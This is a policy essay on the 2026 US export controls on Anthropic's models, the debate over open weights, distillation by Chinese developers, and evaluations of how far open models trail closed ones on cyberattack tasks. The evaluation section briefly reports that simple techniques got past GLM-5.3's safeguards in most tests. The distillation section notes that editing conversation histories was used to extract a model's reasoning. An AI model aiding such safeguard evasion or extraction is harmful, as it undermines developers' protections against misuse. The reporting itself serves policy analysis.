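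Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act and allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, concerns military-intelligence uses and users. This matches a Reuters report, cited in Kim's (2026) *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, that Lutnick feared use of the models by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

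The order went far beyond that worry, since it applied equally to a hospital in Britain and a Canadian engineer at Anthropic. The best justification for this breadth is that an intelligence officer can open an account under a false name from almost anywhere.

The process was also controversial. Section 4817 provides for several agencies to identify emerging technologies together. But according to S&P Global (2026), BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, members of Congress called the order "a significant new application of export control authorities" (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026).

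Although the order concerned foreigners, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). An online service cannot easily tell Americans from foreigners, because a user's location does not reveal their citizenship. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality. Anthropic could comply by switching the models off, which would not have been possible if the weights had been public.

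The main legal dispute was whether access to a hosted model is an export. Mayer Brown called it unprecedented for the government to extend export controls to AI models and to providing access to them. The 2025 rule had not restricted API access. Even the data-centre conditions in AGORA's copy of the rule allowed it unless the government imposed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. The weights do not move when a foreign user sends a prompt, so it is hard to call the exchange an export of the model.

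The government could argue that a foreign intelligence service gains much of a model's ability by using it, wherever the weights are. That is a good reason to want control over access, but not evidence that the existing regulations provide it. The government could also argue, more narrowly, that some answers might contain controlled technology, such as technical details of a weapon. This could justify requiring licences for those answers, but hardly for everything the model writes.

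Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that outsiders had trouble assessing the government's position because it had not published the order.

The Commerce Department began to back down after two weeks. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of named organisations. Lutnick had determined that there were appropriate safeguards against diversion, and Anthropic had committed to working with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", though the letter did not explain what this involved.

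On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models entirely, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The restrictions had lasted 18 days, and withdrawing them did not settle whether hosted access counts as an export.

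## The disputed points: theft, the lag of open models, foreign releases and free speech

BIS wanted to keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists and hostile states, but its rule exempted openly published weights, so a developer could still give those abilities to both by publishing a model's weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* makes this case against the exemption most bluntly. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the exemption could become an "escape hatch", because a country outside the partner list could train a model on American chips and then publish the weights to free them from American control.

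Many people who worry about open weights do not want to ban them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, with limits on each model's openness based on a risk assessment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposed a ban in July 2026 but called for compulsory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. His main concern was that authoritarian governments would build more powerful models than the United States, whether or not they published the weights. He also worried that a capable model might be misused, for example to help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from limits on open ones, although the tests Amodei wants would apply to its models too.

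The case against the exemption is strong for a model so dangerous that a few malicious users could do more harm than everyone else gains from it, but much weaker for a model that mostly answers customer-service questions. It also depends on developers being able to keep closed weights private.

### Theft and distillation

The best-known leaks of weights came through people who had permission to use them. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of the company's models online. Both cases support BIS's concern about who receives weights.

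There appears to be no well-documented public case of a state stealing the weights of a leading closed model. This is only weakly reassuring, because a successful spy has no reason to announce the theft. According to a report commissioned by the State Department and quoted by the blog The Greek Courier (2025), many technical staff at leading AI companies privately judged their employers' security inadequate against a sustained, sophisticated attack. This is second-hand opinion and may be out of date, but the staff had little to gain from exaggerating.

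A foreign intelligence service that steals a model can train away the refusals and use the model for military work, if it has enough chips to run it. It also has a reason to keep the file to itself, because sharing it would give away the advantage. A public release reaches the same intelligence service, along with criminals, terrorists, researchers and people defending computer networks. Theft therefore undermines closed weights as a protection against rival states much more than as a protection against criminals, unless the thief publishes the file, which exposes the public to the same risks as an open release.

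Distillation offers a way to copy a model's abilities from its outputs, without touching the weights. Accusations have accumulated since 2025:

- In April 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party thought it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*.
- In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, as Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, recounted.
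- In April 2026, the White House alleged industrial-scale campaigns, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*.
- In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee cited federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs.

Most of this comes from American companies and officials, and it does not show how much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the leading American models but cannot close the gap completely. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain that model's weakness at cyberattacks, which would fit the idea that copying outputs transfers some skills better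 than others.

If distillation matters as much as Anthropic believes, the AI Diffusion Rule's security conditions addressed the wrong risk, because they protected the weights file but left ordinary API access open. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation histories, a technique that had helped them extract the model's reasoning. If Chinese models fall further behind after this change, distillation was probably important, though tighter chip controls could have the same effect.

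### How far open models trail closed ones

NTIA's early-warning argument works only if open models trail closed ones by enough time for somebody to act. To measure the lag, evaluators test an open model, find a closed model with a similar score, and count the months between the two releases.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did this for cyberattacks in July 2026. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on a simulated company network, where a complete attack required 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. The open models were DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which comes from the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu.

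The latest measurement of the lag, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* for the research group Epoch AI, covers GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a wider range of abilities in the spring.

| Evaluator | Open model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General abilities | About 8 months |
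| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber abilities | 6–7 months |

UK AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so it concluded that the gap was narrowing. Barry's later figure is higher, but it comes from different tests, so it does not show that the gap has widened again. For cyberattacks, about half a year seems a fair estimate, which is less than the nine months NTIA took to produce its report after the executive order.

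An open model that lags on average can still succeed occasionally, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put Moonshot's open model well behind the American leaders. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained the ability to run its own code, while the best models did so on 20 flaws on average. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. An attacker could also make ten attempts, and UK AISI estimated that one long run with GLM-5.2 cost $46. The simulated network had no defenders, however, so real attacks should be harder.

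GLM-5.3 is more worrying. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks for safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). After the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but government testers also found the model to be a large advance. The US government's CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open model so far, and Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to write attack code had more than doubled since the previous version, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

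Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, about four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues compared the two and found that both could build complete attacks on their own. Based on this comparison, the House committees wrote that nobody could still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. Barry's figure doesn't necessarily contradict them, because an open model can catch up in one skill while trailing on an index that covers many.

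In the months between the two models, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. This is probably the best evidence for NTIA's view that closed models can allow more time to prepare, although defenders still have to fix the vulnerabilities they find.

UK AISI warned against applying its cyber results to other abilities. There is much less published evidence on biology, where Amodei worries that attackers may have a strong advantage over defenders. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but its answers may not contain anything dangerous. Regular tests of the lag in biology would therefore be more informative than another cyber comparison. They would also have to be quick. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, recommended that the government assess Chinese models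 within 72 hours of release.

Without training records, it is also unclear whether any open model has passed 10²⁶ training operations. Kimi K3 is a plausible candidate, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). If training used all of them for every token (a small piece of data), it would have reached that total after about 6 trillion tokens. But many large models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. If Kimi K3 used a hypothetical 100 billion, it would have needed about 170 trillion tokens.

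The answer would affect which models the AI Diffusion Rule controlled if it were still in force. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 would be exempt either way because their weights are public. But if matching the best open model now takes more than 10²⁶ operations, the rule's threshold would have risen and exempted some older closed models, so the rule would have protected roughly the latest half-year of progress. If Chinese developers have stayed below 10²⁶ operations through efficient training, the threshold would not have moved.

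### Chinese releases and American rules

Zhipu is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies can send it but does not stop Americans from downloading its models.

R Street, a free-market think tank, asks in *Model Panic* whether restricting one provider controls a capability or just sends users to other providers. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic gave sceptics an example. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model that any company could download and run regardless of borders. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that domestic rules against open weights would hand leadership in open models to other countries.

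This is a good argument against restricting only American models, but it is less persuasive against American policy in general, since Chinese developers still want American chips and, if the accusations are right, the outputs of American models. Amodei would concentrate on both. Hedlin (2026) instead argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the government should make safer American open models a national priority, which would give users an alternative.

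Some American companies already depend on Chinese weights. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation as "Beijing's AI Playbook", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and thinks replacing one of them could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

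The chairmen compared this with Huawei's network equipment, since Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is only partly convincing. Airbnb runs its models on American servers, and the committees accepted that this greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Beijing also cannot switch off a model that has already been downloaded. But engineers can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products until nobody knows where it came from. A model might also behave in ways that ordinary tests miss.

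The committees' 12 recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and create an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). The Select Committee had already suggested in April 2025 that federal agencies and contractors stop buying Chinese models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*. Some departments have banned DeepSeek, but private companies can still use it, according to a July 2026 CNBC story on Slashdot. Congress is also considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

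Limits on federal use could reduce dependence and the risk of hidden flaws in government systems. They would do almost nothing to prevent misuse, because criminals could still use the models. The committees themselves described attacks on South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

China may restrict these weights itself. In July, according to a Reuters report that CNAS cited, its Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly by banning their public release. In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described an emerging system in which developers could freely publish basic models, officials would review advanced ones, and the most sensitive would stay in China. Beijing announced draft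 export controls in October. In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri treated the draft as a sign that Beijing might be moving away from its long support for open weights.

If Beijing adopts strict controls, fewer equivalent models will be available from abroad, which will weaken one of NTIA's main objections to American restrictions. American companies that rely on Chinese models could keep their existing copies but might not get the next version. The final text of the controls, and whether Moonshot and Z.ai publish their next flagship models, should show how far the policy has changed.

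### Whether the government could lawfully stop publication

An American ban on publishing weights would almost certainly face a challenge under the First Amendment. Its opponents would cite cases about source code, the instructions that programmers write. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a mathematician challenged export controls on encryption code. A federal appeals panel decided in 1999 that the licensing system unconstitutionally restrained speech before publication. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

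Free speech protection is harder to argue for weights than for source code. Programmers can learn ideas by reading source code, but nobody can learn an idea by reading a trillion numbers that an optimisation algorithm produced. Most people download weights to make a computer do something. But researchers also study weights directly, and publishing them is one way to share scientific work.

A restriction on publishing weights might survive a court challenge even if weights are speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that code for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the code did. Under that approach, a court would ask whether a restriction on weights burdened much more speech than its purpose required. A rule limited to models found in tests to give real help with weapons would have a better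 chance than one based on the number of operations used in training, which would also cover harmless models.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court described the classic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. To stop a film, a censor had to go to court within a short, fixed time and prove that the film was not legally protected, and that court had to decide promptly.

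If the *Freedman* rules applied to weights, an agency would have a deadline for testing a model and would have to persuade a judge before it could block a release for long. Under ordinary export licensing, by contrast, the exporter has to seek permission, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from much of the usual court review. The *Freedman* approach would protect developers better, but if the agency needed more time, a dangerous model could be released and, unlike a film, could not then be withdrawn from circulation.

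A ban on downloading Chinese weights would raise similar problems, even though the developers are foreign. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political publications from communist countries. The government has much more freedom over which models it buys for itself, so limits on federal use are legally safer. A ban would also be difficult to enforce. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) questioned whether anyone could implement a ban on open weights at all.

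No American court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. The AI Diffusion Rule could have produced a test case, but BIS avoided one by exempting published weights. The courts probably won't settle the question until the government tries to stop a particular release and the developer sues.
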